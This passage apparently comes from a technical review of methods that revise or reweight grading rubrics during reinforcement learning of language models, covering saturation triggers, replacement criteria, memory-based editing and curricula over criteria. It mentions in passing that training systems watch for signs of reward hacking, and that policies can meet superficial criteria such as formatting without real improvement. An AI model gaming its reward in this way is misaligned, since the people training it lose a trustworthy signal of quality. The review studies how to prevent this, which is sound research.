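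The mean length of the policy phases fell from 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second, though it rose for a while in between. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to a better policy that saturates its rubrics sooner. The controller can explain part of the fall, since it lowers the threshold when phases run longer than 25 steps. But once the average drops below 25, the controller raises the threshold, which should lengthen the phases, and they still got shorter. This supports their explanation, although each half contains only about ten phases and the controller reacts with a delay, so it may have overshot.

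They also tried targets of 10 policy steps and 5 rubric steps, which gave a lower benchmark average. A rubric phase can't be 5 steps long with five-step windows, so unless they also shortened the windows, the experiment mainly tested shorter policy phases.

A second controller adjusts the thresholds for sorting groups, with a target of excluding 20% of groups from policy updates. This share includes both diversity-collapsed and rubric-failed groups. If the smoothed share exceeds 20%, the controller lowers the limit on σ and raises the limit on ties, so that fewer groups fail.

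The target appears unreachable, because 24.5% of the groups that Chen and colleagues analysed had exactly equal rewards, and such groups fail at any setting. The controller would therefore keep loosening the test. With the published step size of 0.003, the limit on σ would reach zero and the limit on ties would pass 0.75 within about 125 policy steps. From then on, only groups with eight tied answers would fail. The sorting would no longer protect the policy from most near-ties, but it would also stop excluding groups in which a single answer stood out.

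Chen and colleagues report an old margin below 0.025 for only 5.23% of the cases in their analysis of the generator's training, which does not fit this account. If only groups of eight tied answers failed, nearly every newly stored pair would have an old margin of about zero, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule would usually decide which answer counted as better. The thresholds may have moved less than the published settings imply, or the sample may have left out most of the ties.

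### A trigger for each criterion

The judge in RACE gives one score for the whole rubric, so the method can detect that a group has saturated but not which criterion is responsible. The judge in RARE scores each criterion separately. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement when all eight answers to the prompt receive valid scores equal to the criterion's maximum.

The procedure at each visit to a prompt is as follows:

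1. The policy writes eight answers, and the judge scores them on every criterion.
2. If no criterion has full marks throughout, the rubric stays as it is and the policy trains on the scores.
3. If one, two or three criteria do, a strong model writes a replacement for each, based on differences between the answers that the other criteria miss. If more than three do, the model chooses three of them.
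4. The judge scores the same eight answers on the replacements, and the policy trains on the new totals.
5. The revised rubric stays in use for the next visit. If the model fails to produce a valid revision after several attempts, the old rubric remains.

The cap of three limits how much one revision can change the reward. Every answer had full marks on the replaced criteria, so a revision cannot raise its reward and can lower it by at most those criteria's share of the total points. In a rubric of six equally weighted criteria, replacing three can lower a reward by at most 0.5. The cap does not limit the change for a rubric of three criteria, the smallest size that Tian and colleagues allow, because one revision could replace all of it. The cap seldom mattered in practice, because only 196 of 3,336 revisions (5.88%) began with more than three eligible criteria.

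These 3,336 revisions come from three training runs, one for each kind of video. The runs totaled 334 steps of 32 prompts each, or 10,688 visits to a prompt. RARE therefore revised a rubric on about 31% of visits, whereas RLER requests new criteria on every visit.

RARE triggers revision much earlier than RACE does. In the carbon dioxide example, all four answers named limewater, but their rewards still ranged from 1/3 to 1. RACE would not revise the rubric for such a group, whereas RARE would replace the limewater criterion. Revising early is useful if the remaining criteria are about to saturate as well. But many of the replacements happen in groups from which the policy was still learning, where a saturated criterion does no harm.

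### Why uniformly low scores do not trigger a replacement

A criterion on which every answer in the group scores zero also adds nothing to the differences between them, but RARE keeps it because the policy may not yet have learned to meet a legitimate requirement. If one answer meets it by luck at a later visit, that answer gets a higher reward and the policy can begin to learn. Deleting the criterion would remove this chance to learn and make the task easier where the policy is weakest.

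*RuACT* (2026), a method tested on medical and scientific questions, provides evidence that models can often meet such requirements. The experiments used criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight of its answers to a prompt. When the model answered the same prompts again, its new answers met the criterion in 1.13% of cases. This rose to only 3.38% with general advice to write a good answer, but to 91.25% with the criterion written into the prompt. The test covered only 100 pairs of prompt and criterion, and other tasks may contain more requirements that the model cannot meet.

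A separate judge, which graded the answers on a finer scale, found differences in quality on 71% of the criteria that every answer met and 29% of the criteria that every answer failed. Writing a more precise criterion is therefore more promising when the scores are uniformly high. When they are uniformly low, the policy first has to produce a better answer. *RuACT* handles this case by teaching the policy from versions of the prompt that include the failed criterion.

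Under the per-prompt version of RARE's rule, a badly worded or impossible criterion can stay in a prompt's rubric for the whole run, because nothing makes it eligible for replacement. So can a criterion on which all eight answers get one point out of two. Criteria that every answer fails may be common. During standard GRPO training on medical prompts, *RuACT* counted 122,768 cases of a criterion being applied to a group of answers. Every answer failed the criterion in 25.19% of these cases, and every answer met it in 35.69%.

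### How reliable the signals are

Chen and colleagues examined 32,653 groups from RACE's policy phases to find where exact ties occur. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and every answer scored 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. They conclude that collapse comes from rubrics that every answer already satisfies.

The 95.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 75.4% of all groups scored at least 0.8 throughout. The rates of collapse are more informative. About 31% of the groups with uniformly high scores were exactly tied, compared with 4.5% of the rest. High-scoring groups were therefore much more likely to collapse, but more than two thirds of them could still provide a training signal. A trigger based on the mean reward alone would often start a revision too early, so RACE also requires a low σ.

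A similar pattern appeared in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps. Before training, average rewards and standard deviations varied widely across groups. After training, many groups had little variation in reward, and the largest cluster of these had average rewards near 1.

Collapse from the top can occur alongside the many failed criteria that *RuACT* counted. In its data, 75.06% of groups had at least one criterion that every answer met and at least one that every answer failed. Even when the total reward in such a group is middling, the policy can learn nothing from most of the rubric.

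Counting only exact ties can also miss a gradual loss of signal. Between steps 50 and 700 of RACE's training, the share of exact ties went from 24.2% to 22.4%, with no upward trend, while the average σ fell from 0.073 to 0.064. The rewards were therefore moving closer together in groups that had not collapsed.

These statistics don't show whether the rubric or the policy is at fault, and a judge too weak to apply the rubric properly could also produce the ties. RACE's judge has 1.7 billion parameters, while its policy has 8 billion. Chen and colleagues analysed the scores of the collapsed groups but did not report how many of those groups the sorting had classed as too uniform, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

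RARE's reliability depends mainly on the number of answers in each group. Tian and colleagues took groups of eight answers scored on replacement criteria and drew smaller groups from them at random. They called it false saturation when every answer in the smaller group had full marks but at least one of the eight did not. This happened in 13.2% of cases with groups of four and in 4.73% with groups of six. If only one of the eight answers loses a mark, a random group of four will leave it out half the time and a random group of six a quarter of the time.

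The test treats the result from eight answers as correct, so it cannot show whether eight answers are too few. If the policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, the probability that eight independent answers all meet it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. When they all do, RARE could replace a criterion that the policy still fails 10% of the time.

A follow-up by Tian and colleagues suggests that this is a real problem. At the end of the first pass through the data, they sampled eight new scripts for each prompt whose rubric RARE had revised and scored them on the criteria RARE had replaced. All eight scripts earned full marks on every old criterion in only 56.0% of 940 revisions. In the other 44%, at least one script lost a mark on a requirement that had looked fully met. The policy may have got worse at meeting the criterion after it left the rubric, or the judge may have scored differently the second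 time, so RARE was not necessarily wrong to replace the criteria in all of these cases. Of the individual scripts, 86.6% still earned full marks on all the old criteria.

The same uncertainty affects criteria that every answer fails. When *RuACT* sampled 32 further answers, at least one met the criterion in 17% of cases, and with 64 answers the figure was 21%. *RuACT* notes in its limitations section that labels based on eight answers describe the current sample and are not a fixed property of the policy.

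One remedy is to require the signal to persist over several rounds. *SERPO* (2026), which adapts a policy to the prompts it has to answer at test time, proposes new criteria at fixed intervals but is slower to remove old ones. It marks a criterion as at risk if the scores on it do not vary, or if it favours answers that rank lower overall. It deletes the criterion only after three consecutive at-risk rounds, and a single better round resets the count. For a criterion that the policy meets 90% of the time, requiring it to look saturated in three independent groups of eight instead of one would reduce the probability of a false alarm from 43% to about 8%. But in Tian and colleagues' runs each prompt came up only twice, so a rule that required three rounds would never have replaced anything.

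It is also possible to base the trigger on a direct comparison of answers. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, had a second model, the tutor, compare two of the policy's answers to each prompt at the start of every pass through the data. If the tutor found them equally good, it added a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. Other runs added requirements in the same way but chose the prompts differently:

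| How the method chose the prompts to change | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The tutor found two of the policy's answers equally good | 43.19 |
| At random, 28% of prompts | 42.82 |
| The tutor compared answers from a larger model instead | 42.81 |
| The policy's answers were very similar in meaning | 42.61 |
| The standard deviation of the rewards was low | 42.54 |
| Every prompt | 42.13 |

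The random run changed as many prompts as the tutor did on average. Choosing prompts by low standard deviation or by similarity between answers worked no better than choosing them at random. This raises doubts about RACE, which relies on both kinds of measurement. The limit on the standard deviation was 3 points on a scale of 100, equivalent to RACE's initial 0.03.

The differences are small, however. Judging by the standard errors that Kim and colleagues report for their main method, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The tutor leads low deviation by about two standard errors and random choice by barely more than one. These standard errors reflect only repeated evaluation of the same trained models, and including variation between training runs would make them larger.

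The experiment also tests triggers for revising rubrics only indirectly, since it changed the prompts as well. A low standard deviation may have failed as a signal because it also picks out prompts on which every answer is bad, and adding a requirement makes those prompts even harder. RACE's switch into a rubric phase avoids this problem by counting only groups with a high mean reward. The tutor's choices often departed from a strict limit on deviation. On the prompts it chose to change, the rewards still had an average standard deviation of 6.15 points, more than twice the limit. The judge gave different scores to answers that the tutor, comparing them side by side, often treated as equally good.

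## Choosing what to change and what to keep

A schedule or trigger determines when a rubric is revised, but not what changes. The revising model could replace or reword a criterion, add new ones or rewrite the whole list, and any of these can discard something that still worked. RARE's per-prompt version changes only saturated criteria, *MetaRubric* changes only the wording, and RLER only adds criteria to the original ones. AMARIS allows almost any edit but gives the revising model a record of what happened earlier in training.

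### Replacing only saturated criteria

Tian and colleagues argue that revising a whole rubric, or selecting criteria from a pool, can lose criteria that still separate good answers from bad ones. Their per-prompt rule therefore replaces only saturated criteria and keeps the others, along with the scores the judge has already given on them. The number of criteria and the points available for each also stay the same. The judge scores the same eight answers on the replacement criteria, so the revision affects the current update and the policy doesn't have to write new answers.

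The effect on the rewards is easy to work out. Let tᵢ be the points that answer i earns on the retained criteria, uᵢ its points on the replacements, and M the total available. Before the revision, the saturated criteria cancelled out, so answer i stood (tᵢ − t̄) / M above the group mean. Afterwards it stands

[(tᵢ − t̄) + (uᵢ − ū)] / M

above it. The old differences are still there, and the new ones add to them.

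In the carbon dioxide example, all four answers named limewater. Suppose a new criterion replaces that one and gives a point for warning that too much gas turns the milky liquid clear again, and only answer B gives this warning. The points of A, B, C and D change from 3, 2, 2 and 1 to 2, 2, 1 and 0, and their advantages change from 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 to 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training can now favour B over C, but it favours A less strongly than before, although A's scores on the retained criteria haven't changed. A new criterion can also cancel existing differences. If only D had given the warning, D would have tied with B and C.

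For each replacement criterion, the generator must describe a difference it observed, name the better and weaker answers, and explain why the retained criteria don't already cover that difference. It must also define every score from the maximum to zero. It may not use plot details from the scripts, because a criterion based on one script's plot would penalize good scripts with different plots.

RARE keeps a new criterion as long as its format and scores are valid, even if all eight scripts get the same score on it. In 20.0% of the 3,336 revisions, all eight scripts earned full marks again, and in another 1.8% they all lost the same amount. These revisions removed a requirement and added no new signal for the current update. RARE could reject such replacements without any further scoring, although some of these criteria may distinguish between scripts that the policy writes later.

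### Penalizing flaws or rewarding qualities

Tian and colleagues ran the same procedure with negative, positive and mixed replacement criteria. A negative criterion gives full marks if an observed flaw is absent and fewer marks the worse the flaw is. A positive criterion gives full marks if a desired quality is fully present. In the mixed runs, the generator could write either kind, but had to include both whenever it replaced two or more criteria at once.

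| | Negative | Mixed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions after which scores on the new criteria varied (%) | 78.2 | 76.4 | 67.5 |
| New criteria on which all eight answers later had full marks (%) | 24.5 | 36.3 | 34.1 |
| Gain in script quality over fixed per-prompt rubrics (points out of 100) | 3.82 | 2.65 | 1.98 |

The middle row covers criteria that had lowered some scores in the first pass through the data and were still in the rubric, unchanged, in the second. The negative runs had 846 such criteria, and 207 had saturated again by the second pass.

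The first two rows are hard to compare directly because the runs produced different policies and therefore different scripts. The mixed runs allow a better comparison, since 1,371 of their revisions contained both kinds of criterion and the judge applied both to the same eight scripts. At least one script lost marks on 71.2% of the negative criteria and 64.5% of the positive ones, and score variance was 19.4% higher on the negative criteria. However, the generator selected which differences to phrase as flaws and which as qualities, so this comparison does not measure the effect of wording the same requirement in two ways.

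Scripts earned on average 86% of the points on new positive criteria and only 82% on new negative ones. One might have expected the reverse, since a positive criterion gives nothing to a script that lacks the quality, while a negative one gives full marks to any script without the flaw. Tian and colleagues argue that naming a flaw leaves the policy free to choose how to fix it, which suits tasks with many good answers. This might explain why the policy learned more from negative criteria, but not why scripts it had already written scored lower on them. Perhaps a judge looking for a quality finds some trace of it in most scripts, while a named flaw is easier to confirm or rule out, but Tian and colleagues did not test this.

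The gains in the last row are averages over four training runs for each kind of video. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the finished scripts, which could inflate all three gains but doesn't obviously favor one direction over another. Resaturation is an imperfect guide to quality, since mixed criteria saturated again slightly more often than positive ones, but the mixed runs produced better scripts.

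A prompt for a ghost story shows how replacing a criterion changes what the policy can learn. All eight scripts had full marks for including the elements the prompt asked for. The new criterion was whether the story explained its events. One script kept full marks because its final reveal accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. Two more earned partial credit for incomplete explanations.

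A story could meet the old criterion just by mentioning the requested elements, while the new one requires them to make sense together. Many of the other revisions made a similar change. When a model classified 5,273 negative replacements, 59.5% concerned the function of story elements, concrete detail in scenes, or the progression of the plot. But under the new criterion, a later ghost story with a coherent plot could leave out a requested element without losing points, unless another criterion covered it.

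### Clarifying the wording without changing the requirement

*MetaRubric* deals with a different fault, in which the judge gives credit for content that isn't in the answer. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. A good answer would ask where the patient lives. If the criterion is only "considers the patient's location", an answer that merely notes regional differences can earn the credit. Changing the wording to "asks for the patient's location" prevents this.

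A model that rewrites criteria after reading the policy's answers could gradually redefine each requirement as whatever the policy already does. *MetaRubric* therefore uses the initial rubric as an anchor throughout training. A revision goes through these steps:

1. At the end of a stage, one model reads the initial rubric, the current rubric, the prompt and one of the policy's answers. It may propose a new wording for one ambiguous criterion. It may not add a requirement or weaken one that the policy fails, nor change how serious the criterion is or whether it counts for or against the answer.
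2. A reference panel, which also consists of language-model calls, judges answers to 20 held-out cases by the initial criteria. It does not see the proposal, and the proposing model does not see these answers or judgments.
3. The new wording passes if it raises agreement with the panel by more than 0.02.
4. A separate review checks that the new wording preserves the original requirement and fits the facts of the prompt.

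If the proposal fails either check, the current wording stays.

The agreement test is easier to pass than it looks. If each of the 20 cases contributes one judgment, changing a single judgment moves agreement by 0.05, more than twice the required margin. The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, also acts as training judge, proposer, reviewer and panel, so the panel is not independent and may share the judge's mistakes.

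The test could even reject a good clarification. The panel reads the initial wording, and if it interprets "considers the patient's location" leniently, it will award the point to vague answers. A clearer criterion would then reduce agreement with the panel. The panel's instructions work against this by telling it not to reward generic reassurance and to check whether the exact behaviour is present, but they may not be enough if the model follows them poorly.

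Revision was nevertheless common. In training runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the wording or an associated label changed for 45.2% of the criteria in HealthBench, 29.8% in PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts) and 60.6% in a collection of dental X-ray tasks. These shares seem too high for the published setting, which allows at most one proposal at the end of each stage. The 4,727 changed criteria in HealthBench alone would have needed at least 4,727 stages. The limit may apply to each prompt rather than to the whole rubric collection.

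The average criterion grew by 5.5 words on HealthBench, 3.9 on PubMedQA and 5.6 on the dental tasks. Since the unrevised criteria kept their length, the revised ones must have grown by an average of about 12, 13 and 9 words respectively. Additions of that length could change what a criterion covers as well as clarify it. In one PubMedQA example, a general penalty for overstating the evidence was revised to name two specific claims about the direction of motion that the abstract did not support. This makes the judge's task clearer but narrows what the judge looks for, so it might miss other kinds of overstatement.

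Keeping both the rubric's wording and its weights fixed lowered the score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, by 3.17 points. The wording mattered more than the weights on this benchmark, but less in the dental test. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance could account for part of these differences.

### What an acceptance test can catch

The shared-rubric version of RARE also tests a revision before using it, but it checks the spread and the average of the new rewards, not agreement with a panel.

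| Method | What a revision must do to pass | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| *MetaRubric* | Improve agreement with the panel by more than 0.02 and keep the original meaning | A clearly worded criterion that every answer meets |
| RARE, shared rubric | Produce at least two distinct rewards and shift the average by at most 0.35 | A criterion that separates scripts by an irrelevant feature |
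| RARE, per-prompt rubric | Have a valid format and valid scores for all eight answers | A replacement that every answer meets |

*MetaRubric* tests whether the judge applies the requirement correctly, while RARE tests whether rewards from a shared rubric can still vary. Neither test replaces the other. A criterion that rewarded long scripts would probably pass RARE's test, since scripts differ in length, but *MetaRubric*'s semantic review should reject it as a new requirement. That review would also reject the causal criterion for the ghost story, however useful it was, because the original rubric required something else.

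RARE's limit on the drop in average reward is useful because a large drop usually means that the new criteria are much harder, and once most scripts score near zero, few differences remain to learn from. If every reward fell by the same amount, the advantages would not change, because GRPO subtracts each group's mean. The limit excludes only drastic changes. It would block a revision that reduced the average from 0.8 to 0.4, but allow one that reduced it to 0.45.

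### A memory of earlier diagnoses and edits

A model that revises the rubric using only the latest answers may undo useful edits. Suppose the policy pads its answers, so the model adds a criterion for brevity. Thirty steps later the answers leave out important details, and the model deletes that criterion. The padding returns, and the cycle repeats. Each edit is reasonable by itself, but a model with access to the earlier edits could have tried a criterion that discourages padding without discouraging detail.

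AMARIS, the system of Wu and colleagues, keeps a database for this purpose. It stores three kinds of document throughout training:

- A diagnosis of each answer, which covers signs of reward hacking, whether the performance is normal for this stage of training, how the current rubric may have shaped the answer, and what the policy should learn next.
- A summary of each training step, with recurring behaviour, the weakest criterion and signs of saturation.
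- A record of each revision, with the edits, the history that the editing model consulted and a short lesson for later.

Before a revision, AMARIS retrieves the summaries of the last four steps. It also has a model write ten search queries about the current problems, which can retrieve documents from any point in training. The editing model uses this history to choose between correcting a fault, raising the standard and leaving the rubric alone. It checks whether a fault has occurred before, and raises the standard only if the history shows that the policy has mastered the easier requirements.

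The editing model in AMARIS can create, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria. It has far more freedom than RARE allows, because it can remove a criterion that still separates answers. AMARIS has no acceptance test like those in the table and relies on the editing model to judge the evidence correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested the memory by removing parts of it in runs with a shared rubric:

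| What the editing model could retrieve | GPQA-Diamond (%) | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier steps | 39.2 | 33.8 | 57.3 |
| The last four step summaries | 40.1 | 35.1 | 58.6 |
| Results of ten searches | 39.8 | 35.3 | 58.2 |
| Both | 41.1 | 35.6 | 60.4 |

The full memory also helped on the other four benchmarks, by 0.7 to 1.3 points. The gain of 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is twice the standard deviation of 0.95 that Wu and colleagues found when they evaluated the same trained model repeatedly. Separate training runs would add variation, but an improvement on all seven benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

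Revising the rubric without memory hardly helped. A fixed rubric gave 38.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one that the system revised without memory gave 39.1%. Most of AMARIS's benefit therefore depended on the information the editing model had when it revised the rubric, rather than on frequent updates alone.

It is less clear which part of the memory mattered. Access to four recent summaries of the policy's behaviour produced nearly half of the gain on GPQA-Diamond. Four steps of behaviour are a larger sample than one, so the benefit could come from this extra evidence, even without a record of past edits. No run removed only the edit records, so the experiment cannot show whether the model learned from its earlier revisions.

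More retrieval helped only up to a point. Six or eight summaries worked about as well as four. Raising the number of searches from 10 to 15 lowered the HealthBench score from 35.3 to 34.9, which may be due to noise or irrelevant documents.

### A memory of useful criteria

AMARIS stores a record of what happened during training, while *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) stores the criteria themselves in memory, each with a measure of how well it worked. The SibylSense rubric generator's weights stay fixed, and it improves because it receives better examples from this memory before writing a rubric for a new prompt.

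The measure depends on a few questions with expert answers. In the main experiments there were eight, each with four answers from a language model. A criterion's value is

average of (score of the expert answer − score of a model answer) − instability

where instability measures how much the judge's score varies when it evaluates the same answer repeatedly. If the expert answer earns 1 on a criterion and the four model answers earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the value is 0.5 before this deduction.

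SibylSense differs from RLER, which chooses criteria by the spread of scores. Suppose half of the policy's answers meet a criterion but the expert answer fails it. RLER would favour this criterion, but SibylSense would give it a value of −0.5. Using the expert answer helps to filter out criteria that divide the policy's answers for a bad reason.

In the first pass through the eight questions, the generator sees the expert answers and writes criteria that distinguish them from the other answers. After that, it has to work from the memory, as it will during policy training. The memory groups criteria by topic, and the generator receives the higher-scoring half of each group. A topic whose criteria have modest scores is therefore still represented, even if another topic has many high-scoring criteria.

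An example from summarizing government reports shows how a criterion can become more general. After eight rounds, the memory contained a criterion against excessive detail on funding figures for individual components, with a value of 0.167. By round 20, the same category held a broader criterion against figures or examples not in the original report, with a value of 0.5. For a new report on trade with China, the generator used the older memory to write a criterion that favoured the expert summary no more often than chance. With a later memory, the generator reused the broader criterion, and its accuracy was 75%.

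Even so, comparison with an expert answer can reward superficial features. For medical questions, some of the highest-valued criteria rewarded avoiding markdown formatting, writing a single paragraph or staying within three paragraphs. Their values reached the maximum of 1.0 because the expert answers had a different layout from the model's, even though a policy can learn to meet these criteria without learning any medicine.

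To address this, SibylSense trains a policy on these rubrics and collects new answers from it once the values on a small validation set stop improving. In one case, a man had shown signs of a stroke for five hours. The new answers were detailed and plausible, and the formatting criteria no longer distinguished them well from the expert's. The generator then found a medical difference in the expert's answer, which explained why removing the clot mechanically was more suitable than using a clot-dissolving drug, which works best within about 4.5 hours. The memory gained a criterion, valued at 0.583, for comparing the recommended treatment with its alternatives.

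To test the rubrics, Xu and colleagues trained policies on them and had another model compare the answers with those of the untrained model:

| Source of the rubrics | Wins on medical questions (%) | Wins on report summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 49.6 | not available |
| Generator with a few examples | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| SibylSense, original answers only | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| SibylSense, with harder answers | 60.6 | 52.9 |

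The harder answers helped on medical questions and made almost no difference for summaries. The model that compared responses judged them against the expert answers, which favours a method that selects criteria for resembling those answers. A doctor who judged the medical content without seeing the expert answers might have found a smaller improvement.

SibylSense's memory stores a measured value for each criterion but no history of how the policy changed. AMARIS's memory stores this history but has no comparable measure of an edit's effect, so its editing model has to infer from later summaries whether the edit worked.

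### Keeping a permanent core

RLER never removes the criteria that a prompt started with. *EvoRubric* (Guan and colleagues, 2026), a different method from the EvoRubrics of Ding and colleagues, also keeps a permanent core of criteria. Both methods add and remove other criteria.

A fixed core is most useful when every answer already meets its criteria. If a medical rubric requires a warning about a dangerous drug interaction and all eight answers give it, RLER's filter would delete that criterion from the changing pool. If the criterion is in the core, it stays, and later answers that omit the warning still lose points. The core also preserves knowledge that the revising model may lack, such as that of physicians who wrote the original criteria.

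A criterion can stay in the rubric and still lose influence. In the version of RLER that Tian and colleagues adapted to scripts, each visit adds one to five new criteria, and the pool holds up to five from earlier visits. If there are six original criteria and every criterion is worth one point, the original criteria could go from all of the points to 6 out of 16. An answer that failed one of them would then lose 1/16 of the reward instead of 1/6, and meeting two new criteria would more than make up for the loss.

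Tian and colleagues' results suggest that such dilution may matter. One of their fixed metrics measures whether a script contains what the prompt asked for:

| Type of video | Fixed per-prompt rubrics | RLER | RARE (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D animation | 97.5 | 83.8 | 100.0 |
| Live action | 95.2 | 83.5 | 94.0 |

RLER did much worse than fixed rubrics on this metric, even though it has a permanent core. RARE, which can replace any original criterion, stayed close to fixed rubrics or did better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the core, because the two methods also write and select new criteria differently. In addition, the original rubrics came from differences between early scripts, so some cores may have lacked a criterion for the requested content.

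A method could limit the dilution by reserving a fixed share of the reward for the core. If the core kept half of the reward in the example above, failing one of its six criteria would cost 1/12 instead of 1/16, however many new criteria the pool gained. But a fixed share would protect bad original criteria as well as good ones. *MetaRubric* partly solves this problem because it can repair a criterion that the judge misreads, but it keeps every original requirement, so it cannot fix a criterion that rewards the wrong thing.

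## Ordering and reweighting criteria without rewriting them

A method can also leave the criteria unchanged and adjust only their weights as the policy improves. This applies a curriculum (an order in which a model learns things) to the reward.

Most curricula order prompts rather than criteria. *MRACL* (Liu, Huo and colleagues) chooses training prompts by the policy's current scores for truthfulness, helpfulness, uncertainty and instruction following. Early in training it prefers prompts whose scores are close to the policy's average, and later it prefers prompts whose scores are still low. The four scores keep equal weights throughout, so an answer earns the same reward at the end of training as at the beginning. In a curriculum over criteria, the prompts can stay the same while the reward for a given answer changes. *MRACL* also reports that when prompts followed a fixed order from easy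 to hard, the policy improved quickly for about 40 steps and then got worse. This suggests caution about fixed schedules, but the result may not extend to criteria, because a harder criterion can apply to prompts that the policy already handles well.

### What new weights can fix

In the carbon dioxide example, answers B and C tie under equal weights, although B says that limewater turns milky and C explains why. If the explanation is worth two points instead of one, answers A to D earn 4, 2, 3 and 1 points out of 4. Their advantages become 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34, so training favours C over B. A group made up only of answers like B and C would also provide a training signal again, because its answers would no longer all score the same.

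A criterion's weight doesn't matter when all answers in the group get the same score on it, which happened in about 61% of the cases that *RuACT* counted in medical training. Reweighting therefore can't help when every answer meets every criterion.

Reweighting is enough when the rubric already contains the right requirement, the answers differ in how well they meet it, and its weight is too low. A missing requirement needs a new criterion. A criterion that the judge misreads needs clearer wording, which is why *MetaRubric* rewords criteria as well as reweighting them.

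### More weight for what the policy fails

*MetaRubric* assigns each criterion to one of four severity classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication. Errors on a single criterion are too rare to guide its weight, so the method pools criteria into groups. The members of a group share a severity class and a label for how the criterion changes when one fact in the prompt, such as the patient's age, is different. Each group has an adjustment τ, and

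weight = base weight × exp(τ)

At the end of each stage, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails each group's criteria. Then

new τ = old τ + η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

where η sets the size of the step. The table shows four groups with the same label. The base weights, the failure rates and η = 1 are invented for illustration, and the failure rates stay constant.

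| Severity | Base weight | Failure rate | Weight after one stage | After four stages, no limits | After four stages, τ capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice-to-have | 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.32 | 2.00 |
| Should-have | 2 | 0.5 | 2.21 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Must-have | 4 | 0.3 | 3.62 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Contraindication | 8 | 0.1 | 5.93 | 2.41 | 4.00 |

The average failure rate is 0.4, so τ for the nice-to-have group rises by 0.3 per stage. Without limits, four stages would completely reverse the order of importance. *MetaRubric* therefore limits the size of τ, whether positive or negative, to the logarithm of the smallest ratio between neighbouring base weights. Here the limit is log 2, or 0.69, so no weight can rise above double or fall below half its base value.

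In the last column, should-have criteria still overtake must-have criteria despite the cap, because their weights rise while the must-have weights fall. A further rule keeps the weights in order of severity, but only among groups with the same label, so a should-have criterion could still outrank a must-have criterion with a different label. Several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one. The method also keeps the average adjustment at zero.

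The failure rates determine which weights change and by how much, but the updates happen at fixed times. The rule also doesn't treat a requirement that every answer fails as a special case. It gives that requirement more weight than one that half the answers fail, but the extra weight has no effect until an answer meets the requirement, when it makes that success count for more.

### Waiting for the basics

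Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuCL*, a different group from the one behind RACE, let the policy's performance start the move to harder criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, and prepared the rubric as follows:

1. A strong model proposed 20 general criteria.
2. The untrained policy answered 2,000 training problems. For each answer, a judge decided which criteria applied and which of those the answer met.
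3. Six criteria that applied to at least 99% of the problems went into the rubric.
4. Four with high pass rates became foundational, such as describing only what is visible in the image. The other two became advanced: the steps of the reasoning must follow from one another, and the conclusions must rest on visual evidence.

The reward is

0.7 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × [(1 − λ) × foundational score + λ × advanced score]

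λ starts at 0. Once the average foundational score has been at least 0.9 for 20 consecutive steps, λ rises to 1 over a preset number of steps, so the start of the shift depends on performance but its speed does not. The shift never reverses, and once it is complete, the foundational criteria no longer count.

In practice the trigger may have worked much like a fixed starting time. The untrained policy already passed the four foundational criteria 98.3%, 99.4%, 86.1% and 91.7% of the time, an average of 93.9%. Unless the judge was stricter during training, the shift would have started as soon as 20 steps had passed.

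Chen, Li and colleagues justify starting with easy criteria by their lower relative noise, √(1/p − 1), where p is the pass rate. The relative noise is 0.08 for the easiest criterion and 0.68 for the hardest. But their derivation leaves out GRPO's group average, which makes the variance between answers more relevant. For a pass-or-fail score, that variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.006 for the easiest criterion and 0.215 for the hardest. If eight answers were independent, all would meet the easiest criterion about 95% of the time. The foundational stage therefore probably taught the policy little beyond what it learned from the final-answer reward.

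The ablations compare four rewards:

| Reward | Average on seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.13 |
| Final answer and all six criteria, equally weighted | 57.56 |
| Linear shift to the advanced criteria | 58.41 |
| S-shaped shift (the full method) | 60.06 |

The linear shift's lead over equal weights may come largely from an arithmetic error. On three benchmarks, equal weighting scored 55.44, 50.11 and 77.00. These scores average 60.85, but the published average is 59.29. The linear shift averaged 60.79 on the same three. If the mistake carried over into the overall figure, the correct overall figure for equal weighting is 58.23, and the linear shift leads by less than 0.2 points.

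The S-shaped shift did better than the linear one, though about half of its lead came from a single counting benchmark. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that it did better because it reaches full weight on the advanced criteria sooner, which leaves more time to train on them. If so, using the advanced criteria from the start might work even better. They did not test this or compare the trigger with a fixed starting step.

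They varied how long the foundational score had to stay above 0.9. Requiring 10, 20 or 30 steps gave averages of 57.81, 60.06 and 59.67. They attribute the lower average at 10 steps to moving on too early. But if the score was above 0.9 from the beginning, the runs differed only in when the shift started, at 10-step intervals. A change of more than two points from a 10-step delay would suggest that results vary a good deal between training runs.

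### Switching parts of the reward on a schedule

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) switches from one kind of reward to another after a set number of epochs (passes through the training data). It trains an agent that answers questions by searching for several facts in turn. For the first few epochs, the agent is rewarded only for a correct final answer. After that, scores for the individual steps replace this reward. A separate model writes new criteria for each step and scores the step against them, so the rubric isn't fixed, unlike the one in *RuCL*.

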